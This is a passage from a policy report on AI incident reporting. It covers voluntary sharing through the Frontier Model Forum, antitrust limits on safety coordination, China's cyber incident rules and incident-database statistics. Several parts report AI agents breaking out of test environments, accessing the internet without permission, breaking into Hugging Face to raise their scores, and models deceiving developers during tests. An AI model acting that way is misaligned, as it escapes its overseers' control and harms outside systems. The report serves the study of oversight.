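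The Forum also publishes research briefs. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), a March 2025 brief proposes three tiers for deciding who should see the results of biological safety tests. The brief drew on meetings with biosafety experts, so it is not evidence that the agreement works.

The best-documented use of the exchange is to detect attempts to copy models through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum for this purpose. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while the other two companies and the Forum declined to comment, according to the story as carried by the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

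Distillation can be a safety problem, because a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it is also a commercial problem. US officials estimated that unauthorised copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit. This case shows that competitors can exchange data when doing so protects their revenue, but it does not show that they will share warnings that embarrass them.

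### Should near misses stay voluntary?

The Forum wants near misses to stay in voluntary channels. It argues that companies share openly only if they trust that sharing will not lead to a penalty or a lawsuit, or help a competitor. If a law required developers to report every attempt by a model to get round a restriction, one company might report thousands of harmless attempts, while another read the law narrowly and reported three. The authority would struggle to find the dangerous cases or to compare the companies. An engineer who would otherwise have called a counterpart at another company might also have to ask a lawyer first whether the call would create a duty to report.

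The EU's broad duty to report aviation incidents did not stop the industry from reporting, since reports kept rising, but some governments had little time left to analyse them. AI developers also lack the protection that "just culture" gives European pilots. NASA's voluntary reporting system differs from the Forum's in that filing a report protects pilots from penalties and the public can search the reports.

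Under a voluntary agreement, each company decides which warnings to share, and the most useful ones may be those it would least like competitors to see. Each member also benefits from the others' submissions whether or not it contributes. Without figures on each company's submissions, nobody outside the Forum can tell whether all six contribute or two submit most of the warnings.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how much such judgments matter. If OpenAI had told Forum members in late May that its agents were reaching the internet without permission, Anthropic could have searched its old test records before the July break-in instead of after it, though Hugging Face, which is not a member, would still not have been told.

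Lawmakers could address the Forum's concern about discouraging conversation between developers by attaching a reporting duty to the event itself, so that telling a competitor about it would not affect whether it must be reported. The risk of too many reports is harder to avoid. It is a reason to require immediate reports only for a narrow set of events and periodic summaries of lesser ones, similar to the summaries California requires on internal use. Neither concern explains why the Forum publishes no basic figures. It could publish the number of submissions in each category and the number of members that contributed without revealing any jailbreaks.

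### Why antitrust law matters

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because they can raise prices or deprive customers of better products. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge many others under the "rule of reason", weighing each agreement's benefits and harms to competition.

Exchanging safety facts is much safer legally than agreeing on what to sell or when. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, compares sharing threat indicators, model vulnerabilities and incident reports with sharing cybersecurity data, which US regulators accepted in a 2014 policy statement. Discussions of capabilities, release dates and investment in training are riskier. Some invented messages between developers show the difference:

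| Message | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "This prompt defeats our safeguards, so check yours." | Low | Both companies still make their own decisions about products |
| "Our agents escaped through a flaw in software that you also use." | Low | The recipient learns of a danger, not a business plan |
| "Our next model can do this, and we plan to release it in March." | Higher | The message reveals a product's abilities and timing |
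| "We will wait until June if you do." | Highest | The companies would be limiting what customers can buy |

The Forum's third category, capabilities of concern, comes closest to commercially sensitive information. A warning about what an unreleased model can do also reveals its developer's progress to competitors. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it has not explained how it handles such warnings.

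Legal uncertainty can stop even low-risk exchanges. Just Security reports that companies' lawyers will not let researchers contact counterparts elsewhere about security problems because the law is too unclear, and that small companies may find the legal review especially hard to afford. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, likewise argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter demonstrably beneficial joint testing and information sharing. Bloomberg's sources said that sharing about distillation was still limited for this reason in April 2026.

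Regulators had added to the uncertainty in December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. They began asking for comments on new ones in February 2026 (Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026)). When asked in April about the distillation effort, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief would not discuss it specifically but said his division monitored information sharing in AI (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

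Companies may also overstate the antitrust obstacle. The Forum's members have exchanged sensitive material since 2025, and the 2015 cybersecurity law already protects some of that sharing from antitrust claims. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

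### The call for a slowdown

In June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The issue became more urgent on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow development of its most advanced models until safety research caught up. Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported common federal safety requirements but said companies need not wait for an exemption to begin work.

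Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposal (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers argue that a coordinated slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country.

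The plaintiffs object to companies jointly promising to hold back, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. One difficulty for them is that similar public statements are not necessarily an agreement. The law firm Holland & Knight nevertheless warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat a coordinated slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing statutes offer only partial protection.

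The suit does not challenge the Forum's sharing of vulnerability information, but it could make lawyers more cautious about it because the same companies take part in both discussions. If the companies kept the discussions separate, with different staff and written limits on each agenda, they could more easily show that a warning about a jailbreak was not also a negotiation about release dates.

### Guidance or an exemption

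Regulators and politicians reacted coolly to Amodei's request. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that established companies could use the combination to keep out competitors. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Smaller technology companies also questioned whether an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

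The Justice Department was more open to guidance. Its antitrust head, Stanley Woodward, said the department was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement to cover AI, and offered to meet any developer with a concern. As of 17 September, none had asked for a meeting (Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*).

Most antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which is a harder antitrust case than sharing safety information. Several recommended business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a specific plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions.

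One expert said that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that restrict competition. Another argued that a Supreme Court decision, *National Society of Professional Engineers*, may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. If so, a slowdown agreement could be illegal even if it made AI safer. Guidance could not change that or stop private lawsuits like the subscribers', though a court might find the guidance persuasive.

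An antitrust exemption limited to information sharing would give companies firmer protection without permitting a joint slowdown. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one covering loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and the copying of models by Chinese companies. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) counts systematic querying to distil a model as unauthorised access, which would address the doubts that limited sharing in April. The Act would help information sharing through the Forum most if it also covered near misses in a developer's own tests.

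Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standards organisation could work within existing law. Whether this one could would depend largely on its powers. If it only published a common test for dangerous capabilities, each company could still decide when to release a model, but a joint promise to withhold any model that failed would be much closer to the agreement that the subscribers allege.

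## China: early warning through a central and provincial hierarchy

Chinese companies must report serious cyber incidents to the government within hours, whereas members of the Frontier Model Forum choose what to tell each other. China's binding rules mostly concern computer networks and cover AI mainly when it damages a network. China's leaders have also called for an early-warning system for AI itself, but so far it consists largely of plans and technical guidance.

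### From the company to Beijing

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, data and much of AI. Its incident reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and apply to anyone who builds or runs a network in mainland China, or provides services through one. They define an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data and applications on it, and also harms the state, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, a software defect or a human mistake.

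Who receives an incident report, and how soon it is due, depends on who runs the network. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) set out the reporting routes in a question-and-answer document published by Huanqiu, *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025). "Critical information infrastructure" means systems, such as power grids, whose failure could seriously harm national security or the public.

| Who runs the network | First report goes to | Time allowed | Onward report, if the incident is in the top two grades |
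|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of critical information infrastructure | The regulator for its sector, and the police | 1 hour | Regulator to the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, within 30 minutes |
| Central government department, or a body directly under one | The department's own cyberspace office | 2 hours | That office to the national CAC, within 1 hour |
| Anyone else | Provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | Provincial office to the national CAC, within 1 hour, and to other provincial departments at the same time |

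The measures do not state when these periods start. The law firm Latham & Watkins thinks they probably run from when the operator becomes aware of the incident (*China’s CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*).

An annex sorts incidents into four grades. An incident reaches a grade if it meets any one of that grade's thresholds. Some of the thresholds appear below, and AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) gives a fuller list.

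| | Particularly major | Major | Relatively major |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose personal information leaks | 100 million | 10 million | 1 million |
| Direct economic loss (yuan) | 100 million | 20 million | 5 million |
| Complete failure of critical infrastructure | 6 hours | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| People who lose utilities or transport | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Reposts of harmful information from a hacked official or major news site | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

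Smaller incidents are classed as "general". The evidence suggests that companies don't have to report these, although Latham & Watkins reads the measures as requiring it. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) says the duty starts at "relatively major" incidents, as does the English text in China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. AnJie Broad noticed that the official online form offers only the top three grades, but the firm suggests that cautious companies report general incidents anyway.

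A first report needs only basic facts about the organisation, the event, the damage and the response. The company can add the cause and the likely course of events later, within 72 hours of the first report according to AnJie Broad's translation of the official form, or within 24 hours according to China Law Library's translation of the measures. A full analysis, including who was responsible, is due within 30 days of the incident's resolution.

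These deadlines are far shorter than those in the EU's AI Act or California's law. Companies can report through one hotline, 12387, or a matching website, whereas US companies face many overlapping federal requirements. But companies in China must still follow their own industry's reporting rules and tell the police about suspected crimes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) also has a separate emergency plan for data incidents in the industries it oversees, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, which has its own four grades.

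Provincial offices also have no deadline for passing relatively major incidents on to Beijing. If the same faulty software cut off 200,000 people in each of five provinces, five offices might each hold one report. Staff who run the national website could spot the pattern if all five companies filed there.

### Which AI events companies must report

China's incident measures contain no category for AI and no threshold for injuries or deaths, which shows why the World Internet Conference's survey did not count general cybersecurity laws as AI incident reporting. Two other sets of rules fill some of the gaps. According to Latham & Watkins, data regulations in force since January 2025 require companies to report security defects in their network products and services within 24 hours if the defects threaten national security or the public interest. The 2023 interim measures on generative AI require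 providers of public services to report illegal content they discover.

| AI event | Incident measures | Another duty |
|---|---|---|
| An agent takes over a company's servers and causes a loss of 6 million yuan | Yes, as relatively major | Police, if the company suspects a crime |
| An agent enters the servers but the damage stays below every threshold | Probably not | Police, if the company suspects a crime |
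| A developer finds a security defect in an AI product that could disable water pumps | No, because nothing has happened yet | Yes, within 24 hours |
| A chatbot produces content that is illegal in China | Not by itself | Yes, under the generative AI measures |
| A model deceives its developer during a test | No | Probably none |
| A model confuses micrograms with milligrams and injures a patient | Unlikely, because the harm is to a person | Not under these cyber rules, though medical rules may apply |

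The 24-hour rule covers hazards, so it gives earlier warning than the EU's AI Act does, but it still depends on a company recognising both the defect and the danger to the public. For incidents, as under the planned US rule for infrastructure companies, the operator of the damaged network must report, not the developer of an agent that broke in. Operators must contractually require security and maintenance firms to tell them about incidents. That would bind a developer that maintains a bank's systems, but not one whose agent broke in from outside.

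### What happens to reported flaws

MIIT, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, which took effect on 1 September 2021. A company that learns of a vulnerability in its own hardware or software must report it to MIIT's platform within two days, whatever its severity and even if no one has exploited it. The platform passes the report to a police-run notification centre and to the national computer emergency response centre, known as CNCERT. The rules generally forbid anyone to publish a flaw before the vendor has a fix. They also forbid sharing information about unpublished flaws with foreign organisations or individuals, except the vendor.

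These rules are well suited to flaws in the software that runs an AI agent, but not to prompts that get a chatbot to explain how to make a pathogen, because such prompts may not involve any defect that a patch could fix.

The government has pressed companies to do more than the rules require. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool. MIIT suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well, even though the two-day reporting duty applies to vendors and Alibaba was not the vendor.

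Companies can rarely write and distribute a fix within two days, so officials hold details of flaws that attackers can still exploit. Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* argued that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, probably because of the new reporting requirement. That inference rests mainly on timing. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced a possible route from company reports to state hackers. Reported flaws were shared from MIIT's database through CNCERT with partners that included a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Neither report traces a particular flaw from a company's disclosure to an attack.

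Even without such a case, the suspicion makes the system less useful for early warning, because it gives foreign companies with engineers in China a reason to keep those engineers away from their most sensitive security work. That caution does more harm as AI models find more flaws.

### Penalties, leniency and bad news

Operators that fail to report face penalties under existing laws. The Data Security Law sets a maximum fine of 2 million yuan for failing to report, or 10 million if the most sensitive class of data is involved, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties*. Violations of the personal information law can cost up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. If a late, incomplete, false or concealed report leads to serious harm, the company and the individuals responsible face heavier punishment.

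Under the measures, officials may also reduce or waive penalties for a company that had reasonable protections, followed its emergency plan, limited the damage and reported on time. AnJie Broad calls this a safe harbour, but it is weaker than the US aviation waiver because officials can decide whether to grant it, whereas a pilot who meets fixed conditions receives the waiver. A company that discovers its own negligence cannot be sure that reporting will help, and the final report must identify who was to blame.

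Local officials may have reason to play down an incident, since a serious failure can damage their careers. The best evidence comes from outside computing. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied a programme that gave each Chinese province annual ceilings for accidental deaths and made promotions harder for officials who exceeded them. Reported deaths were just below the ceilings much more often than just above them, which suggests officials had adjusted the figures. Figures for cyber incidents may be easier to adjust than death counts, because a provincial office can question an estimate of economic loss and so keep an incident out of the grades that are reported to Beijing.

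The CAC seems to have anticipated the problem. Its measures make agencies and their staff accountable for not following the reporting procedures, and encourage individuals and organisations outside the company to report. An engineer could bypass a manager or a local official by using the national hotline or website. But the online form requires the reporter's name, employer and mobile number, and none of the measures' 14 articles provides for confidentiality or protection from retaliation.

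### An AI agent cuts off a province's electricity

Suppose an electricity supplier uses an AI agent to balance supply and demand across a province of 40 million people. At 9 a.m. the agent misreads sensor data and switches off several substations. Staff notice at once that 1.2 million people have lost power. The incident is major because more than a million people have lost a utility.

The first recipients depend on whether the government has designated the supplier's systems as critical information infrastructure. In electricity, the National Energy Administration and its local counterparts oversee cybersecurity and organise this designation, under *电力行业网络安全管理办法*. The systems of a supplier this size would probably be designated. The table gives the latest times if everyone uses the full period allowed.

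| Time | If the systems are designated | If they are not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Supplier tells the energy regulator and the police | |
| 10.30 a.m. | Regulator tells the national CAC and the Ministry of Public Security | |
| 1 p.m. | | Supplier tells the provincial cyberspace office |
| 2 p.m. | | Provincial office tells the national CAC and other provincial departments |

Officials in Beijing would learn of the incident within 90 minutes in the first case and within five hours in the second. In the first case, the measures do not require anyone to tell the provincial cyberspace office, so the energy regulator or the police would have to inform it. If only 200,000 people had lost power, the supplier would still have to report, but nobody would have a fixed deadline for telling the national CAC.

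The outage is also a power accident, so a second procedure applies under the State Council's *电力安全事故应急处置和调查处理条例* (2011), which has its own four grades and rules on emergency response and investigation. Accident investigators may examine the substations while the cyber authorities examine the software. They would need to compare evidence to see that the agent's decision caused the physical failure.

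Residents would know about the blackout but might never learn its cause. The incident measures do not require the supplier or any agency to publish a report. They also do not require anyone to warn the agent's developer or other suppliers that use the agent. The energy regulator could warn the suppliers it oversees, but a water company using the same agent would depend on a different regulator for a warning. Even after every Chinese grid had fixed the fault, researchers and foreign utilities might have no chance to learn from it.

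If an engineer had stopped the agent before it reached the substations, the incident measures would not have required a report. The 24-hour rule on defects might have, but only if someone had classed the agent's error as a security defect in a product. An unreliable judgement about sensor data does not obviously qualify.

### A system for AI, still mostly planned

China's leaders have described a broader system. At an April 2025 study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response for AI. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, closely echoes those remarks, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation.

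Five-year plans influence budgets and officials' priorities, so their wording matters even though it creates no duties for companies. Concordia notes that the plan names only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as specific risks. Around the same time, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, called for an emergency mechanism for AI that spans several departments and holds regular drills. His call suggests that no such mechanism was working well at the time.

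Inside Privacy's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law and Incident Reporting Regime* describes amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, that added AI to the statute. The amendments commit the state to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks but do not specify who must report what.

In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* counted his contribution among the event's main safety news. His presence raised the political standing of AI safety. It did not change companies' reporting duties, which the CAC and the ministries had set.

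*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeats the same phrase on monitoring, warning and response in a principle on preventing loss of control. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published the framework on 14 September under the CAC's guidance. The framework also describes models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores, which closely matches the Hugging Face attack. It cautions that agents pursuing legitimate goals could cause large cyber incidents without warning.

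The frameworks have treated sharing incident information as good practice since the first version in 2024, which called for a mechanism to report and share information on AI risks and threats. The 2025 version added shared risk databases and channels for public complaints, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which describes the documents as a toolbox, not new law. When the third version came out, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said that industry bodies could pass incident information and official notices to security firms and businesses that use AI (quoted in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026)). The water company in the example would then get the warning it lacked, if the alliance received the information and was in contact with the company.

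The third version's appendix on agents also recommends that organisations give each agent its own identity, limit its permissions and require human approval for high-risk operations, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. Separate identities would make reports more useful because the electricity supplier could check its logs and tell investigators within minutes which agent had switched off the substations.

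Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that China should strengthen AI risk monitoring and early warning, build a supervision platform and regularly publish guidance on risks (HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*). Regular guidance would give companies more information about risks than they have now. But Chen's ministry also conducts espionage, so companies might hesitate to send the platform details of their weaknesses if the ministry helped to run it.

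### The emergency response centre and other technical bodies

Officials rely on technical organisations to interpret reports. The most important for incidents is CNCERT, which has worked under the CAC since 2018. The 12387 website and email address are on CNCERT's domain, and people can also report through its WeChat account. Its role in passing on warnings is older. MIIT's *互联网网络安全信息通报实施办法* (2009) entrusted it with collecting, analysing and publishing internet security information from provincial telecom offices, carriers and domain registries. China therefore has an established body that can combine reports from many places, which the United States lacks for AI incidents.

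CNCERT also works on AI directly. It organised the drafting of the 2025 framework, and one of its staff, Zhang Zhen, is a vice-chair of an AI standards group that first met on 31 March 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* lists the group's other leaders. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and called at the first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The remaining vice-chairs come from a police research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, MIIT's research arm), and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign researchers link to the Ministry of State Security. The people who write the standards thus come from several of the bodies that would receive warnings, which should help those bodies agree on terms. This arrangement also places intelligence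 interests close to the system's design.

CAICT's safety benchmark includes topics such as a model's "appeal for power", but its update for the first quarter of 2025 gave results only for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. All 15 models tested hallucinated more than 10% of the time. Hallucination matters to ordinary users, but the unpublished topics have more to do with loss of control.

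### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

Concordia publishes some of the warnings that official bodies do not. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, launched in late 2025, tests models from leading Chinese and foreign developers for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. One set of tests measures what a model can do, and another measures how safely it behaves, for example whether it refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index. If two models are equally good at finding software flaws, the one that refuses fewer requests to attack a company has the higher index.

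Because Concordia repeats the tests, it can detect a trend before anyone is harmed. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Six weeks after it published that finding, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Concordia released version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Because the platform had changed, the August results are comparable with earlier quarters only if Concordia scored the older models in the same way.

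The platform has no access to companies' internal logs and can test only the models that developers make available. It would have missed the improvised message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May, which was the more specific warning. No one is required to act on the platform's findings either. If a Chinese developer's index triples, the developer does not have to explain the change to the CAC, which is not required to ask about it.

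## Incident databases: finding a trend in pooled reports

Unlike Concordia's platform, which tests what models could do, public incident databases record what AI systems have already done. Anyone can read them, whereas the reports that companies file with governments are confidential. With enough records, a database could show that one kind of harm is becoming more common. But the largest databases get most of their cases from the news, so their totals also depend on which incidents journalists report.

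### How the databases find their cases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID), and a leaderboard of submitters encourages people to send more. By October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents, supported by 5,300 reports. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor scans reputable media for reports of harm.

The two databases have very different totals. In 2024, *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, cited more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014. Computing's *UK needs system to record AI misuse and mistakes, says thinktank* traced that figure to the OECD's database. It is over eight times the AIID's total from more than a year later. A difference that large probably reflects how the two databases count incidents.

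Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. The British cases that Computing found in the OECD's database included one entry for a government algorithm that wrongly flagged large numbers of people for possible benefit fraud and one for facial recognition cameras at railway stations.

News coverage omits most near misses and any harm that nobody traces to AI. It can also come late. For example, OpenAI's agents first edited DSEwiki in May 2026, but a database that relied on the press could not have listed the case until September.

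### Treating incidents like an epidemic

Health officials have long worked with case counts that rise when more people take a test as well as when more people fall ill. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI. As with aviation reports, a rising count of AI incidents may reflect heavier use or more attention instead of greater danger.

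During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments could not wait for perfect data, so they divided the epidemic into phases and matched their measures to each phase. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident. The last column shows how their rules classified 128 months of self-driving incidents in the AIID.

| Phase | Meaning | Share of months |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which does not prove that none happened | 57% |
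| Rare occurrence | Occasional incidents without sustained growth | 0% |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents increase faster than use of the technology | 13% |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate that controls have not reduced | 10% |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm | 20% |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents, because controls work | 0% |

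The method has five steps:

1. Estimate how many recent incidents have not yet reached the database. For self-driving cars the average delay was 170 days.
2. Divide the count by a measure of use, such as miles driven.
3. Where publicity distorts the count, adjust for it with data on Google searches.
4. Look for lasting shifts in the result, and assign a phase from the level of risk and its recent trend.
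5. Ask experts on the technology to weigh that output against everything else they know, and to declare a phase.

The paper tested whether the first four steps would be enough by comparing the AIID's data on self-driving cars with California's. The state requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. From January 2019 to February 2025, the AIID recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series were barely correlated, at 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Phases assigned to each series separately agreed in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. The AIID's figures showed two of the five lasting shifts in the state's figures.

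Some of this mismatch was inevitable, because the state counts minor collisions that no newspaper would cover. Still, a regulator relying on the AIID alone would have misjudged the phase in most months.

Adjusting for mileage also changed the result. The number of incidents in the AIID was flat, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall. The paper describes this as a declining trend, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the rate may not have changed at all.

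The paper's fifth step is to read the AIID's reports without using the state's data. It leaves out Teslas, which had human supervisors, and identifies three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, the first involving its rival Cruise in June 2022, and the crash in October 2023 after which Cruise left the market. The paper concludes that people who know the industry can declare a phase when a statistical model cannot. The evidence for this is thin, because the analysis was done with hindsight on a well-known history and, as the paper acknowledges, the turning points mark changes in how many cars were on the road rather than in how dangerous each car was.

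### The deepfake result

For deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), there is no official count to check against. The AIID recorded 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make, so the authors estimated use from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub, where programmers share code. When incidents were adjusted for estimated use, risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The raw count didn't surge until 2023.

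This suggests that adjusted data could give a warning about a year earlier. But the shift was identified after the later data were available, and an analyst in the spring of 2022 would have seen only a month or two of slightly higher numbers. A program's popularity is also only a rough guide to how often people misuse it.

The result held when the authors varied their assumptions. Their six-phase rules classified deepfakes since 2022 as "endemic, mitigated", but they judged the risk "unmitigated" because nothing had been shown to reduce it at a structural level. A narrower measure seemed to work for a time: the adjusted risk fell sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. It did not fall in this way after broader measures such as the EU's AI Act. No company can recall deepfake software that thousands of people have copied, whereas Uber suspended its self-driving cars immediately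 after a fatal crash in 2018.

Labels like these spread quickly. In early 2026 the AIID's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar statement to a "study". Abraham and colleagues, one of whom founded the database, use the episode to argue for making such declarations more carefully. To get better data, they also propose extending Article 73 of the EU AI Act to incidents of every severity, with reporting deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days and a safe harbour for companies that report.

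### What pooling can and cannot detect

Official reports would avoid some of the problems with news, but they often go to many different agencies. In an example with invented numbers, ten agencies each expect 0.5 reports a month about one kind of AI failure. Reports arrive independently and at a steady rate, so each agency's monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, unconnected events. If an agency expects λ reports, the chance of receiving exactly k is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!.

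With λ = 0.5, an agency has a 60.7% chance of receiving no reports in a month, a 30.3% chance of one and a 7.6% chance of two. The chance of three or more is only 1.4%, so an agency that sets its alarm at three will rarely have a false alarm. A central office that adds up all ten agencies' counts expects five reports a month, and gets about the same false-alarm rate by setting its alarm at 11.

| | One agency, alarm at 3 | All ten pooled, alarm at 11 |
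|---|---|---|
| False alarm in a normal month | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Alarm in a month when the rate has tripled at every agency | 19% | 88% |
| Alarm in a month when the rate has tripled at one agency only | 19% at that agency | 4% |

Pooling reports makes a trend easier to detect because random variation grows more slowly than the count. If incidents triple at every agency, the expected pooled count rises from five to 15, far outside its normal range. The expected count at a single agency rises only from 0.5 to 1.5, and one or two reports there could easily be chance.

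The office could instead watch the ten local alarms and act whenever any of them went off. This would catch a general tripling 88% of the time, the same as pooling, but it would give a false alarm in about 13% of normal months, roughly ten times as often as pooling.

Pooling reports slows detection when a problem is local. Suppose one agency's region has bought a faulty tool, and the rate of reports there stays at three times normal. On average, that agency's own alarm would take about five months to go off, and the pooled alarm nearly two years, because the extra reports are a small share of the pooled total. A government therefore needs central monitoring for problems spread thinly across the country and local monitoring for those concentrated in one place.

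Real report counts vary more than this. In a Poisson distribution, the variance, which measures how widely counts scatter, equals the mean. In the data that Abraham and colleagues modelled, it was 12 to 14 times the mean, partly because incidents and publicity come in bursts. If the pooled count had a variance 12 times its mean and followed the negative binomial distribution that they use instead, the alarm at 11 would go off in about 15% of normal months. The office would have to set its threshold from past data and accept that a higher threshold misses more real increases.

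### Why real reports do not add up

Agencies can pool counts only if they are counting the same thing. Suppose three bodies record one overdose caused by the prescription tool (again, an invented case):

| Field | Hospital safety database | Device regulator | News-based database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 3 March, when the patient received the dose | 10 March, when the software company found out | 2 April, when a newspaper reported it |
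| Cause | Human error, because a doctor approved the dose | Software fault | "AI mistake" |
| Product | The prescription tool | The tool's version number | The developer of the underlying model |

An analyst who combined the three would count three incidents over two months, each with a different cause. Sidhu and colleagues found the same kinds of disagreement in the definitions and forms that organisations use now.

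The AIID counts near misses as incidents and the OECD does not, so the sum of their counts has no clear meaning. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, includes events that "potentially" cause harm, but only if they have become public.

The EU's draft form for high-risk systems has fields for an incident's start, end and detection, but does not define these moments. The "end" could be when engineers fix the system or when the harm stops, which may be months later. An alarm based on monthly counts depends on everyone dating incidents the same way.

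Some incident forms ask an open question about what went wrong, while others offer a list of causes. A hospital may know only that the dose was wrong. If it guesses at the cause on the form, people using the database may mistake the guess for a finding.

**Duplicates.** Nobody has settled whether one flaw that causes errors in forty hospitals is one incident or forty. Counting it once hides the scale of the harm, but counting it forty times can make it look like many separate flaws. A database could avoid the choice by giving the flaw one identifier and linking all forty events to it. Cybersecurity already has unique identifiers for publicly known software vulnerabilities.

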